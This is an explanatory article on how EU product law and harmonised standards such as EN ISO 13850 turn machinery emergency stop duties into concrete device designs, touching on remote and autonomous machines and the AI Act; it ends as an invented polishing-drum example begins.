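# How harmonised standards turned EU machinery stop duties into concrete designs, and whether they can do the same for AI

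## How does EU product law divide the work between legal duties and technical standards?

An emergency stop is a function that a person starts with a single action, usually by pressing a large red button, to halt a machine and prevent or limit harm. The European Parliament and the Council of national ministers adopt the law that requires machinery to be stoppable in an emergency. Engineers on standards committees wrote the technical standard, ISO 13850, that specifies how an emergency stop should behave. No EU law obliges a manufacturer to follow that standard, but if a manufacturer follows its European edition, the authorities must start by assuming that the stop is lawful. Much of EU product law works this way.

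### Why the EU stopped writing technical detail into law

Before 1985, each European Community product directive (a law that member states carry over into their own national law) contained every technical and administrative requirement for the products it covered. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes this "Old Approach" in its Blue Guide, a manual on product rules published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2022). It says national authorities usually went into such detail because they had little confidence that firms would be rigorous about health and safety. Until 1986 the member states also had to agree unanimously, so one government could hold up a directive over a single technical point.

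The *Cassis de Dijon* case of 1979 concerned a French liqueur that German rules kept off the German market. The Court of Justice held that a member state may shut out another state's goods only if they fail some essential requirement. EU law therefore had no need to harmonise non-essential rules, because they could never justify blocking a product.

Six years later the ministers turned this into a method. The Council of the European Union's *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* (1985) rests on four principles. Directives contain only essential requirements, chiefly on safety. Standards bodies write the technical specifications that manufacturers need to meet those requirements. The specifications stay voluntary. National authorities must nevertheless presume that a product built to the specifications satisfies the essential requirements, while a manufacturer who departs from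 them must prove that its product does. Paul Channon, a British minister who attended the meeting, told Parliament a fortnight later that the arrangements would "simplify and speed up" the setting of product standards (Hansard, 1985). The New Approach produced some 27 directives, against about 700 traditional ones for industrial products. Each covers a broad class of goods or hazards, so they still reach across whole industries.

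The Commission acknowledges in the Blue Guide that the method does not suit every field. It works only where legislators can separate the essential requirements from the technical specifications, the products are similar enough to share requirements, and the hazards are suited to standardisation. Machinery meets these conditions fairly easily, since even products as different as a press and a conveyor can share a hazard, such as trapping a hand.

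Standards alone were not enough for national authorities to trust goods they had not inspected, so in 1989 and 1990 the Council added common procedures for conformity assessment, the process by which a manufacturer shows that a product meets the law. The 2008 update, the New Legislative Framework, kept the division between law and standards. It strengthened the surrounding system with accreditation of testing bodies, a fixed meaning for the CE marking, model clauses for future product laws and, most importantly in the Commission's view, market surveillance, the checks by national authorities on products already on sale.

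Machinery came under the New Approach early. According to the European Commission's *Guide to application of the Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC* (2024), the EU adopted the first Machinery Directive in 1989, and the revised version has applied since 29 December 2009. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) succeeds that version and keeps the same division between legal duties and technical standards.

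### From legal requirement to cited standard

EU product law starts with essential requirements, each of which states a result or names a hazard and leaves the technical solution open. But the 1985 resolution calls for wording precise enough to create enforceable obligations and to let a certification body judge a product against it when no standard exists. Leaving the solution open means legislators need not amend the text each time technology changes, since authorities judge compliance by the state of technical knowledge when the product reaches the market.

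Next, the Commission consults the member states and issues a standardisation request, its formal order for standards in support of a given law. It can address the request to three European bodies: CEN for most branches of industry, CENELEC for electrical engineering and ETSI for telecommunications. A request identifies the legal provisions that need support and sets target dates (Bisconti and Galisai, *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, 2026). For example, in its *Draft standardisation request to the European Committee for Standardization* (2024), the European Commission seeks standards from CEN and CENELEC for the new machinery Regulation.

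Once the standards bodies accept a request, they are responsible for drafting the standard. Experts in national delegations write the text, using "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. European Commission officials may attend as observers. In September 2025, the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into AI standards. The Commission told the Ombudsman that its officials monitor the work and explain the law, but cannot interfere in the technical content as long as the standard follows the proper procedure and meets the legal requirements.

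The European Commission's *Vademecum on European standardisation in support of Union legislation and policies* (2015) requires a harmonised standard to specify means of meeting the law, so a clause that only repeats the legal requirement is not enough. Drafters should also avoid undated references to other standards. An undated reference points to the latest edition, so if a committee revises that standard, a manufacturer who does not adapt at once could lose the presumption of conformity without noticing. ISO 13850 cites the 2005 edition of IEC 60204-1, the main standard for the electrical equipment of machines, but cites ISO 13849-1, on the safety-related parts of control systems, without a date.

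ISO 13850 is an international standard that entered EU law through a parallel European process. BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the British edition, lists the two committees that prepared the standard, ISO/TC 199 and its European counterpart CEN/TC 114. CEN adopted the international text unchanged as EN ISO 13850:2015, but only the European edition can give the presumption of conformity, because only it contains the annex that links the standard to the law.

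Annex ZA of a harmonised standard shows which essential requirements the standard's clauses are meant to cover, so manufacturers and authorities can see how far the presumption of conformity extends. In EN ISO 13850:2015, the annex lists a single requirement of the Machinery Directive, number 1.2.4.3 on emergency stops, and confers the presumption only "within the limits of the scope of this standard". It also warns that other requirements and other directives may apply to the same product. Bisconti and Galisai call the mapping "a contract with the presumption of conformity", and they argue that a vague one weakens the presumption and invites litigation.

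The national standards bodies then collect comments on the draft in a public enquiry and hold a formal vote on it. Once a standard is adopted, CEN's members must implement it, though manufacturers don't have to follow it. CEN approved EN ISO 13850 on 5 September 2015, and the standards bodies of 33 countries had until May 2016 to make it a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. A manufacturer selling across Europe can therefore work from one standard on emergency stops instead of possibly dozens.

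At this point the standard exists but has no special legal effect. The Commission assesses whether the standard satisfies the request and the requirements it aims to cover. The Commission may refuse to publish the standard's reference in the Official Journal, or may attach restrictions. If satisfied, it publishes the reference through a formal decision. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2023/1586* (2023) is one such decision for machinery. Publishing the reference is called citation, and the presumption applies from the date of publication.

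When a standards body revises a standard, the Commission usually lets both editions give the presumption of conformity for a transitional period, then withdraws the reference to the old one. The European Commission's *Summary of references of harmonised standards published in the Official Journal* (2024) lists current and withdrawn machinery references together, so manufacturers have to check which ones still apply.

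### What the presumption of conformity does

The presumption is a rule about evidence and does not change the underlying legal duty. According to Bisconti and Galisai, a firm that follows a cited standard can point to a shared method instead of defending each part of its own approach. The Commission overstated the effect when it told the Ombudsman that manufacturers who rely on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant" with the corresponding legislation. It describes the effect much more carefully in its own Blue Guide.

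If a manufacturer builds the emergency stop of a packaging machine to EN ISO 13850, authorities must presume that the stop meets requirement 1.2.4.3, as far as the standard covers that requirement. They do not have to presume anything about the machine's guards or noise. The standard does not help the maker of a hand-held grinder, because it excludes hand-held machines. It also excludes machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. A manufacturer who applies only some of the relevant clauses gets the presumption only for what those clauses cover, and must document how the product meets the remaining requirements.

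The manufacturer also remains responsible for the risk assessment. It first identifies the machine's hazards and determines which essential requirements they bring into play, and only then picks standards that deal with them. A machine may have a hazard that the committee never considered, and following the standard does not address that hazard. *Presumption of conformity*, guidance from KAN, a German occupational safety body that works on standards, likewise warns that publication in the Official Journal does not guarantee that a standard covers every necessary aspect.

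A manufacturer can lawfully use a national standard, an international one or an in-house specification instead of a cited harmonised standard, provided that the result gives the level of protection the law demands. The manufacturer then bears a heavier burden of proof. The technical file, which authorities may ask to see, has to explain in more detail how the chosen solution meets each requirement, for instance through a deeper risk assessment or a comparison with the harmonised standard. In 1985 the Council expected such a manufacturer to obtain an attestation from an independent body, but whether that is necessary today depends on the product.

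EU law offers several routes of conformity assessment, known as modules, and legislators choose among them according to the risk. They range from the manufacturer checking its own design and production to a notified body, an outside organisation designated by a member state, examining the design and auditing the whole quality system. Manufacturers can assess most machinery themselves. For the more dangerous categories in Annex IV of the Machinery Directive, they may do so only if they apply cited standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, they must involve a notified body. The new Regulation requires a notified body for a short list of products in Part A of its Annex I, even if the manufacturer applies such standards. The European Parliament's summary of the Regulation gives the test for inclusion as a "serious inherent potential risk".

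When the assessment is complete, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the machine. The marking is the manufacturer's own statement that the machine meets all the EU rules that require CE marking. For most machines, no public authority has looked at the design by then.

### How authorities can contest a product or a standard

Since authorities mostly check products after they go on sale, they must be able to rebut the presumption. Under the safeguard clause, a member state that finds a product dangerous must restrict it or take it off the market, even if its papers are in order, and must tell the Commission why. In 1985, the Council of the European Union distinguished three possible causes: the product follows no standard and fails the essential requirements, the manufacturer applied a standard wrongly, or the standard itself has a shortcoming. If the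 Commission finds the measure justified, the other member states must also act against the product.

A shortcoming in a harmonised standard may affect every manufacturer who relied on it. EU law deals with such shortcomings through a separate procedure, the formal objection. In the preamble to the Machinery Directive, the European Union asks for "a clear distinction" between disputing a standard and acting against a machine. Once a European standards body has adopted a standard, a member state or the European Parliament can object at any time that it does not entirely satisfy the requirements it aims to cover. The Commission consults the member states and then decides whether to publish the standard's reference, publish it with restrictions or refuse to publish it, or, if the reference is already published, whether to keep, restrict or withdraw it. A pending objection blocks publication until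 the Commission has decided. If a member state has justifiably acted against a product that complied with a harmonised standard, the Commission must start an objection itself.

Even a successful objection does not change the standard's text. Only the standards bodies can revise or withdraw a standard, and the Commission controls only its legal effect. If the Commission objects to one clause, it can exclude that clause from the presumption of conformity and ask for a revision, but it cannot rewrite the clause itself.

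### Types A, B and C

Standards bodies arrange machinery standards in three layers so that they need not solve the same problem again for every kind of machine. Type-A standards set out basic concepts and design principles for all machinery. The central one is ISO 12100, which covers risk assessment and risk reduction. Type-B standards deal with one aspect of safety, such as noise or safety distances (type B1), or one kind of safeguard, such as guards or two-hand controls (type B2). Type-C standards give detailed requirements for a particular machine or group of machines.

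ISO 13850 is a type-B2 standard. It treats the emergency stop as a safeguard that works in much the same way on a lathe as on a bottling line, whatever energy drives the machine. Where a type-C standard differs from ISO 13850, the type-C standard takes precedence, according to the introduction to BSI's edition. A committee that knows one class of machine well can therefore depart from the general design if that machine's hazards require a different one. A type-C standard is also more convenient for manufacturers, because it can cover many of a machine's essential requirements, while ISO 13850 covers one.

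Article 40 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, adopts this structure. Authorities must presume that a high-risk AI system built to a cited harmonised standard meets the Act's requirements, as far as the standard covers them. CEN and CENELEC are drafting the standards in a joint committee, JTC 21, under a Commission request, which *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) identifies as M/613.

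## What does EU machinery law itself say about stopping a machine?

Annex I of the European Union's Machinery Directive, *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006), sets four requirements on stopping. EN ISO 13850 covers one of them, requirement 1.2.4.3, which is a few short paragraphs long.

Section 1.2.4.1 covers the normal stop. Every machine must have a control that brings it safely to a complete stop, and each workstation must have one that stops some or all of the machine's functions, depending on the hazards. The stop control must take priority over the start controls. Once the machine or its hazardous functions have stopped, the machine must cut the energy supply to the actuators concerned, meaning the motors, cylinders and similar parts that drive its movements.

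Cutting the energy is not always practical. For instance, a robot arm that has to hold its position between tasks needs power in its motors. Requirement 1.2.4.2 therefore allows an "operational stop", which leaves the actuators energised, as long as the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition. Requirement 1.2.4.4 covers machines that work together, such as those on a bottling line. Their stop controls, including the emergency stops, must be able to halt all related equipment that would be dangerous to leave running.

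None of these duties is absolute, even when the machine's hazards make it apply. If the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet an objective fully, they must design the machine to come as close to it as possible.

### The emergency stop, sentence by sentence

A legal rule about a safety device can require a result and leave the means open. It can require a property, such as visibility, without fixing how to provide it. Or it can prescribe part of the design. Sorting the law's sentences into these three types gives an idea of how much the law settles by itself, though the legislators did not label them this way and a few could fit more than one type.

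| What 1.2.4.3 requires | Kind of rule |
|---|---|
| The machine has one or more emergency stop devices, so that people can avert actual or impending danger | Design prescribed |
| The controls are clearly identifiable, clearly visible and quickly accessible | Property required |
| The device stops the hazardous process as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks | Result required |
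| Where necessary, the device triggers certain safeguard movements or permits someone to trigger them | Result required |
| When the person lets go, the device stays engaged and sustains the stop command until someone specifically overrides it | Design prescribed |
| The device cannot engage without triggering a stop command | Design prescribed |
| Only an appropriate operation disengages the device | Design prescribed |
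| Disengaging the device permits a restart but does not cause one | Design prescribed |
| The function is available and operational at all times, in every operating mode | Property required |
| The device backs up other safeguards and does not replace them | None of these: a rule about the machine's protection as a whole |

The manufacturer must fit every machine with an emergency stop unless an exception applies. One of the two exceptions, which also limit the scope of EN ISO 13850, covers machines on which an emergency stop would not lessen the risk, either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not enable the special measures the risk calls for. A machine might qualify if its ordinary stop control is just as fast and easy to reach. The Directive does not list the machines that qualify, so the manufacturer has to justify the exception from its own risk assessment.

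The other exception covers portable machinery that people hold or guide by hand, which has its own stop duty. Under the 2023 Regulation, a hand-held machine must present no risk of continued operation after the operator releases the handles. The operator must also generally be able to start and stop it without letting go. A person using a grinder already has both hands on the machine, so a separate button would add little.

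The stop must be fast, but a violent stop can hurt people too. Under the general rules on control systems, no moving part of the machine, and no piece it holds, may fall or fly out, so a manufacturer cannot simply choose the most abrupt stop available. The law is wider than the standard because it also covers "safeguard movements", which are actions beyond stopping, such as reversing a pair of rollers to free a trapped hand. The European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices* (2015), which its Machinery Working Group approved in November 2014, notes that the 2006 edition of EN ISO 13850 does not deal with functions such as reversing or braking, even though they can be part of an emergency stop.

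The sentences on engagement and release require the machine to stay stopped after someone hits the stop control and lets go. Releasing the device must take a deliberate operation, and even then the machine must not move until someone also operates a start control. The legislators evidently had in mind something very like a latching push-button. A spring-loaded button that pops back when the hand leaves it would fail these requirements unless some other part of the device stayed engaged.

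Other parts of Annex I exempt the emergency stop from some rules that apply to other controls. Controls must normally be outside the danger zone, but an emergency stop may be inside it where necessary. If a machine has several control positions, using one must prevent use of the others, except for their stop controls and emergency stops. A selected operating mode overrides every other mode but not the emergency stop.

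These sentences can decide real cases, as the Commission's paper shows. Some small machines, such as bench drills, come with a "flap stop", a yellow flap that covers the ordinary start and stop contacts and has a red mushroom-shaped button on it. Hitting the button makes the flap press the stop contact underneath. The device looks like an emergency stop, but if a user leaves the flap open, the red button does nothing. The working group therefore concluded that the device cannot ensure availability at all times and does not meet 1.2.4.3. The group needed no standard to reach that result. It also refused to count light curtains and pressure-sensitive mats as emergency stops, because they are protective devices under another requirement. The manufacturer has to provide an emergency stop as well.

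So the committee that wrote the standard had more to work from than a general duty to make machines safe. The law already required a dedicated stop device that latches, does not restart the machine when released and cannot be disabled by any operating mode.

### What changed between 1989 and 2023

Most of this wording goes back at least to the first Machinery Directive (89/392/EEC). The European Communities' *Essential Health and Safety Requirements* (1989), Annex I of that Directive, already covered normal stopping, emergency stopping and "complex installations" in section 1.2.4. It included both exceptions, as well as the requirements for visible and accessible controls and for a fast stop without new hazards. Member states had to apply the Directive from 1 January 1993, though for most machinery they also had to accept products built to their old national rules until the end of 1994.

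The rule on engagement did change. The 1989 version required the control to remain engaged and said it must not trigger the stop "before being in the engaged position". Read literally, this meant a half-pressed button should do nothing until it latched. The text also did not expressly rule out a button that latches without stopping anything, which would lead people to believe that a running machine was about to stop. *Council Directive 93/44/EEC* (1993) replaced the passage with the present one, under which the device cannot engage without triggering a stop command. These two faults appear to be the reason for the change, but that is inferred from comparing the texts, because the preamble mentions only the correction of "certain imperfections". Member states had to apply the new wording from 1 July 1994.

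The New Approach aimed to leave corrections of this kind to standards committees. But the ministers had written the latching behaviour into the Directive, so they could correct it only by amending the Directive.

A codified version, Directive 98/37/EC, gathered up the amendments in 1998. The 2006 Directive then made several additions:

- It introduced the operational stop. In 1989 the duty to cut the energy supply after a normal stop had no such exception.
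- It added the sentence that the emergency stop function must be available and operational at all times. The 1989 text had only exempted the emergency stop from being overridden by the selected mode.
- It added the sentence that emergency stops are a back-up to other safeguards, which bars a manufacturer from fitting a red button in place of a guard.
- It widened the workstation stop from "moving parts" to "functions", which can include hazards without movement, such as a laser beam.
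- It widened the duty for connected machines from equipment "upstream and/or downstream" to all related equipment.

The 2023 Regulation replaces the Directive from 20 January 2027. It leaves the four stop requirements almost unchanged, apart from replacing "must" with "shall" and extending the text to "related products". The new wording will not require manufacturers to redesign an emergency stop that already meets 1.2.4.3.

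### Remote stopping and autonomous machines

The new material on stopping is elsewhere in the Regulation, mostly in the chapter on mobile machinery. That chapter goes back to *Council Directive 91/368/EEC* (1991), which excluded the travelling function from section 1.2.4. Instead, the driver of a self-propelled machine needs a main device for slowing down and stopping. If safety requires it, there must also be an emergency device with fully independent controls in case the main one fails. The 2023 Regulation keeps the exclusion, so the emergency stop duty does not govern how a travelling machine stops.

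In 1991, remote-controlled machinery had to stop automatically if the driver lost control. The 2023 text requires an automatic and immediate stop in four cases: the driver loses control, the machine receives a stop signal, the system detects a fault in a safety-related part, or no validation signal arrives within a specified time. The last case matters most when the radio link is dead, because no stop command could get through.

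The Regulation is less prescriptive than the 2006 Directive about wireless control in general. The Directive required a machine to stop automatically whenever it did not receive correct control signals. Under the Regulation, a failed connection "shall not lead to a hazardous situation", and the manufacturer decides how to achieve that. The legislators may have been thinking of machines for which an abrupt stop is not the safest response. The requirement on power failures now also covers the loss of a network connection.

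The main novelty is machines that work without a driver. In the preamble, the European Union cites recent machinery that is "less dependent on human operators" and gaps in the old Directive. The Regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with a mode in which all its essential safety functions work within its area without permanent interaction of an operator. A supervisor watches over the machine from a distance, though not necessarily all the time, through a "supervisory function" that the manufacturer must provide where relevant.

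This function must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning, and alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations that require intervention. It may only allow the supervisor to stop the machine, start it, or move it to "a safe position and a safe state". The machine must not be able to operate when the function is inactive. Neither the general definitions in Article 3 nor the special ones for mobile machinery explain "safe state", a term the AI Act also uses in its duty on stopping.

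The function may allow these orders only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational. This makes sense for a remote start, but taken literally it also applies to a remote stop, so a supervisor whose camera fails would lose the stop command when it might be needed. The drafters probably relied on the machine to protect people by itself, with the remote stop as a back-up, like the emergency stop on a fixed machine. The machine's control system must perform the safety functions even when orders come from a distance, and the machine must work in an enclosed, guarded zone, carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or both, depending on the risk assessment.

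EU machinery law also covers machines whose behaviour evolves as they learn. The control system must keep such a machine within its defined task and movement space and prevent changes to settings or rules that could lead to hazardous situations, including changes made during learning. That should prevent a machine from learning to bypass its own stop function. It must also be possible "at all times to correct" the machine so that it remains inherently safe. The Regulation does not specify whether correcting it means stopping it, adjusting it or reloading its software.

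### What the law leaves open

For all this detail about how an emergency stop behaves, an engineer could not build one from the legal text alone. It leaves at least these matters undecided:

- The colour and shape of the control. It has to be clearly identifiable, but red on yellow is not in the Directive. The European Commission takes the colours from EN ISO 13850 and another standard, EN 60073.
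- The number of controls and where they go. "Quickly accessible" implies no particular height or distance. The answer depends on the size of the machine, the number of operators and the position of the danger zones.
- The force needed to operate it. The device must withstand the considerable forces that a person in an emergency may apply, but no figure limits how hard that person should have to push.
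- Its reliability. A fault in the control system must not lead to a hazardous situation, yet there is no maximum failure rate and no rule on duplicate circuits.
- The manner of stopping. The duty to cut the energy supply appears under the normal stop. Requirement 1.2.4.3 does not specify whether an emergency stop should cut power at once or brake the machine first, and it sets no time limit.
- The way to release it. An "appropriate operation" could be a twist, a pull or the turn of a key.

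Protective collars were one such gap that neither law nor standards had filled by 2014. Makers of construction machinery sometimes put a raised ring around the button to prevent accidental presses and keep debris from jamming it, but the ring can also get in the way of a hand. That year the working group could say only that a full collar was unacceptable "in principle", though tests might show that a particular one was suitable. No relevant standard yet contained requirements for an acceptable collar, although a proposed amendment to EN ISO 13850 included a test method.

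## How did ISO 13850 and its companion standards turn the duty into a specific device?

The first European standard on emergency stops, EN 418, came out in 1992, the year before member states had to apply the first Machinery Directive. Its successor, ISO 13850, fills most of the gaps in the legal text. It specifies the colour of the control, the permitted ways of stopping the machine and a minimum level of reliability. It leaves the circuit and components to other standards, and many choices to the manufacturer's risk assessment.

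### From EN 418 to the 2015 edition

ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, based the first international edition, ISO 13850:1996, on EN 418. Its requirements fill about three pages and already describe the device familiar today, a red control on a yellow background that latches when operated and does not restart the machine when released.

The second edition followed in 2006. Its foreword, reprinted in EN ISO 13850:2008, lists two significant changes: a person must reset the stop command manually, and the device must latch mechanically. The first edition already required latching and a manual reset, so these changes tightened existing rules. The mechanical latching requirement appears to rule out a button whose "pressed" state exists only in electronic memory.

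CEN adopted the second edition in 2006 and reissued it in 2008 with the same technical content because the 2006 Directive was about to replace its predecessor. The 2008 version has two annexes, one for each Directive, so a manufacturer could keep using the same standard through the changeover.

The third edition, from 2015, is the current one. It adds to the 1996 text a minimum reliability level and rules on which part of an installation each device stops. In 1996 the committee thought an extra label might be useful, but the 2015 edition recommends having no text or symbols on the button or its background. The 2015 annex also links the standard only to requirement 1.2.4.3, whereas the 2008 annexes link it to all of section 1.2.4 on stopping. The narrower claim suits a standard that has little to do with normal stops.

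The law and the standard developed side by side, so legislators did not simply set the aims and leave engineers to supply the details. The 1996 standard describes the emergency stop as a back-up to other safeguards, ten years before the Directive did. The 1993 amendment to the Directive and the 1996 standard both contain, in almost the same words, the rule that a device must not engage without generating a stop command. The ministers may have taken this rule from EN 418, or the committee may have taken it from the ministers.

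### Does the 2015 edition fit the new Regulation?

ISO reviews its standards every five years. The ISO (2015) catalogue entry lists the 2015 edition as the published version, with no successor. ISO confirmed the edition in December 2020 and began another review, now closed, in October 2025.

Formally, the standard does not yet support the 2023 Regulation, because its Annex ZA refers only to the 2006 Directive. The Commission intends to cite most existing machinery standards again under the Regulation. The first list should appear before the end of 2026, according to *New Machinery Regulation*, a status report by the CE-marking consultancy IBF Solutions that was last updated in October 2026. The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027.

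Before that, the technical committees compare each standard with the legal requirements that are new or significantly different. If a standard does not cover one of them, the Commission may cite it with a restriction on the presumption of conformity. Commission officials have illustrated this with a standard on two-roll mills, machines that squeeze plastic or rubber between rollers. The possible restrictions concern protection against corruption of software and data, the reliability of control systems, and moving parts.

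Citation under the Regulation should be easier for EN ISO 13850, because the Regulation barely changes requirement 1.2.4.3. But the Commission has not yet cited the standard, and manufacturers cannot rely on it under the Regulation until it does.

On remote stopping, the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) ask for new standards on autonomous mobile machinery, with or without a supervisory function, and on machines whose behaviour evolves. The first deadline was 20 January 2026 and the follow-up deadline is 20 January 2034. IBF Solutions reports that CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline for at least part of the work.

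### What the emergency stop function must do

ISO 13850 distinguishes the emergency stop device, which a person operates, from the emergency stop function, which includes everything the machine then does. The equipment that performs the function typically has an input, a processing part and an output. On an electric machine, these might be a button, a safety relay that monitors the button, and contactors, the heavy-duty switches that connect the motor to its power supply.

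The emergency stop function must be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode, but it must not disable other protection. The 2015 edition gives the release of trapped people and fire suppression as examples. Some equipment may therefore have to keep running after an emergency stop. For example, if the stop cut power to a magnetic chuck, which holds a workpiece in place, the workpiece could fly off.

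Clause 4.1.1.6 requires that a person be able to decide to use the emergency stop without considering its effects. People would hesitate if pressing the button could drop a load or ruin a furnace, so the designer has to deal with those consequences in advance. The machine must also stop without any further intervention, so a design that needs a second person to apply a brake would not comply.

**Stop category.** IEC 60204-1 classifies stops by what happens to the power:

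- Category 0 removes power from the machine's actuators immediately.
- Category 1 keeps power on while the machine comes to a controlled stop, then removes it.
- Category 2 also makes a controlled stop but leaves the power on.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on the risk assessment, and both categories end with the power to the actuators off. The 1996 edition gives two examples of how to do this other than by switching off the electricity: using a clutch to disengage the moving parts from their source of mechanical energy, and blocking the fluid supply to a hydraulic ram.

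A stop device's **span of control** is the section of the machinery that it stops. By default, each device must stop the whole machine. The designer may divide a large installation into several spans if, for example, stopping everything would create additional hazards or "unnecessarily affect production". The second reason is surprising in a safety standard, but the legal duty to stop dangerous related equipment still applies.

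Where there are separate spans, a person at the button must be able to tell what it stops, preferably from its position or a pictogram, without reading instructions. Using one device must not increase the risk in any span or prevent someone from starting an emergency stop in another. When setting the boundaries, the designer has to consider what people can see from each position and whether they could recognise a hazard there, for instance by its noise or smell.

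**Reliability.** ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions from performance level a, the lowest, to e. The grade depends largely on the expected rate of dangerous failures, which are failures that prevent the safety function from working. IDEC's *ISO13850*, a switch manufacturer's guide, reports that the 2015 edition of ISO 13850 requires at least level c, or safety integrity level (SIL) 1 under the alternative standard, IEC 62061. Level c corresponds to between one and three dangerous failures per million hours. SIL 1 corresponds to between one and ten, so it is a less strict minimum.

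The 1996 edition set no such minimum, and the new minimum only partly fills the gap in the law. The legal rule on control-system faults is requirement 1.2.1, and Annex ZA of EN ISO 13850 does not list it among the requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer who wants the presumption of conformity with that requirement needs another cited standard as well.

### What the device looks like and how it releases

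The control must be red, and any background must be yellow as far as is practicable. IDEC explains the advice against text by pointing out that machine operators speak many languages, so someone who cannot read a label may hesitate, and that even someone who can read it will probably react faster to the colours alone. Any arrow showing how to release the button should be nearly the same colour as the button, so that nobody mistakes it for an instruction on how to stop the machine.

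Each operator control station must have a device unless the risk assessment shows that one is unnecessary. Any other place the assessment identifies, such as an entrance, exit or loading zone, must also have one. Hand-operated controls should be between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above the floor or platform. This height is a recommendation, so a manufacturer with a good reason may mount a button higher.

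Besides buttons, the 1996 edition lists handles, bars, wires, ropes and, in specific applications, foot pedals without a protective cover. Ropes suit long conveyors, where a worker may be far from the nearest button. Under that edition, a broken or detached rope must trigger the stop, though it makes an allowance for places where this is difficult, such as open-cast mines. The reset control should be where a person can see the whole length of the rope, because whoever pulled it may still be in danger.

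After an emergency stop, start commands must have no effect on the stopped operations until a person resets the function by releasing the device. The machine's instructions must tell users to inspect the machinery and find out why someone stopped it before they release the device. The 2015 edition advises against devices that need a key to release, although the law allows them, because a key left in the button can injure the hand of the next person who hits it.

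Key-release buttons did have the advantage of preventing others from releasing the stop while a colleague was inside the machine. IDEC points out that the standard does not require measures to prevent such an unintended reset. The company suggests buttons that each worker can secure with a personal padlock, and it sells such buttons.

The 2015 edition also deals with the raised rings around buttons that had troubled the Commission's working group a year earlier. To prevent accidental stops, the designer must rely on the button's position as far as practicable, and can also choose a different type, size or shape of device. They should avoid a protective ring, or shroud, unless it is necessary and other measures are not practicable. Any shroud must have smooth edges and must not make the button harder to operate. According to IDEC, switch guards were not permitted at all before this revision.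 That seems too strong, at least for the 1996 text, which only advises that measures against accidental use should not impair access.

Portable controls create the opposite problem, because someone may press a stop button that does nothing. Some teaching pendants, the hand-held units used to program robots, can be unplugged or work by radio. An unplugged pendant can still have a red button that looks as if it works. The 1996 edition of ISO 13850 only advised care. The 2015 edition requires at least one permanently available emergency stop on the machine itself, plus at least one measure to prevent confusion: a button that lights up only when active, a cover for inactive buttons, or proper storage for the pendant.

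### The chain of component standards

ISO 13850 cannot contain the details of every circuit and valve. It refers the designer to ISO 12100 for the risk assessment, to ISO 4413 and ISO 4414 for hydraulic and pneumatic systems, and to several other standards for electrical ones:

1. IEC 60204-1 covers the electrical execution, including the stop categories.
2. IEC 60947-5-5 covers electrical emergency stop devices with a mechanical latch. In 1996 an IEC subcommittee was still preparing a standard on them, and the European version followed in 1997.
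3. IEC 60947-5-1, in its Annex K, covers the contacts inside the device. The European Commission's working group paper states that electrical switches in an emergency stop should have "direct opening action" in line with this annex.
4. ISO 13849-1 or IEC 62061 covers the reliability of the complete function.

Direct opening action means that pressing the button forces the contacts apart through rigid parts. An ordinary switch may depend on a spring to separate its contacts. If the spring breaks, or an electrical surge welds the contacts together, current keeps flowing after the button is pressed. With direct opening, the force of the hand separates the contacts even if they stick.

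Most machine builders can buy a button made to IEC 60947-5-5 instead of designing the latch and contacts themselves. The button alone does not make the emergency stop compliant, because the builder can still put it in the wrong place or connect it to an unreliable circuit.

Two of the standards that ISO 13850 refers to have since been revised. It still cites the 2005 edition of IEC 60204-1, although a newer European edition has existed since 2018. Its reference to ISO 13849-1 is undated, so it now means the fourth edition, published in 2023, which the committee could not have seen in 2015. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1*, an overview by the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, warned that it would be quite some time before the new European edition became a harmonised standard. A designer therefore has to check both which edition ISO 13850 refers to and which one gives the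 presumption of conformity.

### From legal phrase to hardware

The left column of the table paraphrases requirement 1.2.4.3. The clause numbers are from the 2015 edition, and the hardware is what a typical electric machine might have.

| Legal requirement | Clause or standard | Resulting hardware |
|---|---|---|
| One or more emergency stop devices | 4.3.2 | A button at each control station and at other points that the risk assessment identifies |
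| Clearly identifiable and visible | 4.3.6, 4.3.7 | A red mushroom-shaped button on a plain yellow plate |
| Quickly accessible | 4.3.2, 4.5 | A button 0.6 to 1.7 m above the floor, normally without a shroud |
| Stops the hazardous process as quickly as possible without additional risks | 4.1.1.5, 4.1.3 | Contactors that cut the power at once, or a drive that brakes the motor before they do |
| Triggers safeguard movements where necessary | Outside the standard's scope | Whatever the risk assessment or a type-C standard calls for, such as rollers that reverse |
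| Stays engaged after release of the hand | 4.1.1.2, IEC 60947-5-5 | A mechanical latch |
| Cannot engage without a stop command | IEC 60947-5-5 | A latch and contacts that work together in one device |
| Disengages only by an appropriate operation | 4.1.1.2, 4.1.4, 4.3.6 | A twist or pull release, with a key only as an exception |
| Disengaging permits a restart but does not cause it | 4.1.1.2 | A separate start button |
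| Available at all times in every mode | 4.1.1.2, 4.3.8 | A stop circuit that the mode selector cannot bypass, and a fixed button in addition to any on a detachable pendant |
| Backs up other safeguards | 4.1.1.3 | No extra hardware, but the guards remain necessary |

The row on safeguard movements is the one real hole, and ISO 13850 gives no presumption of conformity for that part of the requirement.

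### An invented example: a drum that takes eight seconds to stop

Imagine a steel drum, one metre in diameter, that turns once per second and polishes metal parts. A conveyor feeds it. An electronic unit called a variable-speed drive powers the motor and controls its speed. If the power goes off, the drum coasts for 8 seconds. If the drive brakes the motor, the drum stops in 2 seconds, but the drive needs power to do this. Guards enclose the drum. The operator stands at a panel by the conveyor, and a second worker occasionally clears jams at the discharge end.

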